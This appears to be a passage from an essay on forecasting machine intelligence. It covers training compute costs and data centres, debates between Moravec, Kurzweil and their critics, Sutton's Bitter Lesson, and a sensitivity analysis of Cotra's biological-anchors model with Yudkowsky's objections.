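The best models nevertheless became more expensive to use because they are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning. The cost of running the leading model on a test rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 each year. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast as the best scores overall, so about half of the visible progress on this test came from spending more to run the models.

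### Data centres instead of $1,000 machines

Capable AI systems came from the most expensive computers in the world. Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025 and hardware worth about $7 billion, by Pilz and colleagues' estimate. The fastest AI supercomputer of 2019, the US government's Summit, cost about $200 million. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Colossus's successor has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and a new one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip.

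Moravec had ruled out such expensive machines for ordinary human work. He was right about running a single mind, but a company that trains one model can sell its work to millions of customers at once. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Colossus is two million times as fast as Moravec's estimate for a brain, far beyond the thousandfold he had allowed for training. A machine that just meets that estimate, at 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need

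5 × 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 400,000 years,

to train Grok 4 at 40% of its peak speed.

By late 2026, leading AI systems contributed to real research but could not reliably replace a skilled employee. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Yet *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, none met its standard for employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Forecasters disagree about human-level AI partly because those who expect it soon extrapolate this index, which has risen faster since late 2024, while others point to work that is long, messy and hard to score. They also disagree about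 what happens once AI does AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that hardware limits will not matter if better software alone can speed up further improvements in software. If the XLab researchers are right that large advances need large experiments, those limits will slow progress.

### Would software keep up?

Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts assumed that software would soon follow the hardware, which critics have long considered their weakest premise. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an MIT Technology Review article, that faster computers would not be enough because programmers would first need a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They thought this understanding doesn't grow exponentially because each discovery about the brain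 reveals more to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake". AI programs of the time supported their argument, since each did one task well and failed outside it.

Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as his critics claimed. He estimated that the genome, which holds the design of the whole body, compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that only about half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that the brain must repeat a few patterns many times and learn the rest. He also cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

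The argument from the genome is weaker than it looks, because a short description can be hard to find and a genome only works inside a cell that can read it. But Kurzweil was right that a fairly simple design can learn most of what it needs. Developers built today's language models, for example, without the theory of thought that Allen and Greaves had considered necessary. Kurzweil had expected them to copy the brain region by region, but they didn't do that either. The complexity brake may well be real for neuroscience, but AI developers avoided it.

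In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first tried to build in what people know about the task. This helped for a while, but methods that used more computation for search or learning eventually did much better. Sutton thought the underlying reason was the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers who assume they will always have the same amount of computation build in human knowledge, and a few years later someone with far more computation does better without that knowledge.

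The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. He argued that they still design the network, choose the training data and adjust the learning process, and that computer vision depends on networks designed to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the image. The transformer fits both positions, since people had to invent it, but its advantage grew with the amount of computation. Sutton's explanation needs correcting because the computation behind the victories since 2010 came mostly from larger budgets, which can't grow several-fold a year forever.

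### Cotra's model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined hardware prices, spending and algorithms to forecast when someone could afford to train a model that would transform the economy. She estimated the compute this requires from several comparisons with biology. The smallest was the computation a brain does from birth to adulthood, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 30 years. The largest was the computation of all nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a network about as large as a brain. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, puts her median at 10³⁵ FLOP.

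Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years, with growth slowing later in the century. She expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of American GDP. Her median date was about 2050, and she considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

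A simplified version of the model lets us test how much each assumption matters. It multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar and by algorithmic gains (doubling every 2.5 years), and leaves out Cotra's ceilings on the last two.

| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Doubling time of algorithmic gains | Compute required | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 years | 10³⁵ | 2037 |
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 10³⁵ | 2044 |
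| 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 10³⁵ | 2046 |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 10³⁵ | 2055 |
| 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 10³⁰ | 2032 |
| 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 10⁴¹ | 2070 |
| 2.5 years | 7.6 months (3 times a year) | 10³⁵ | 2033 |

Doubling or halving the speed of hardware progress moves the forecast date of machine intelligence by less than a decade, because spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving either way. The date would move much further in a forecast based on hardware prices alone. The compute requirement affects the date most and is the least certain number in the table.

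Cotra's hardware assumption matches the measured trend for 32-bit arithmetic. Her assumptions for 2025 imply that the largest training run would cost $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is close to the compute used to train Grok 4. She underestimated how fast spending would grow and, if the usual estimate of a threefold gain in efficiency each year is right, how fast algorithms would improve. In 2022 she moved her median forecast earlier, to about 2040.

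Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the brain's total is almost no guide to what an AI needs. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that machine intelligence arrives when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The compute an AI needs depends on what its builders know and falls whenever they discover a better method. He also pointed out that Cotra's date, like those in many earlier AI forecasts, was 30 years away.

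Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the model to set loose bounds rather than to pick a year. If brain-sized networks and very long training are enough, the necessary compute becomes affordable within this century, and a better method would only bring the date forward. Cotra's range of 17 orders of magnitude also reflects most of the ignorance Yudkowsky complained about. But with such a wide range, the choice of a median is largely a matter of judgement, so Yudkowsky's criticism of the date stands.

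Models trained with more compute have kept improving since 2021, and developers can measure this without reference to the brain. This supports a narrower use of compute in forecasts than Moravec's or Cotra's. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the amount of compute at which a machine becomes as capable as a person, which cannot be determined by measuring hardware.
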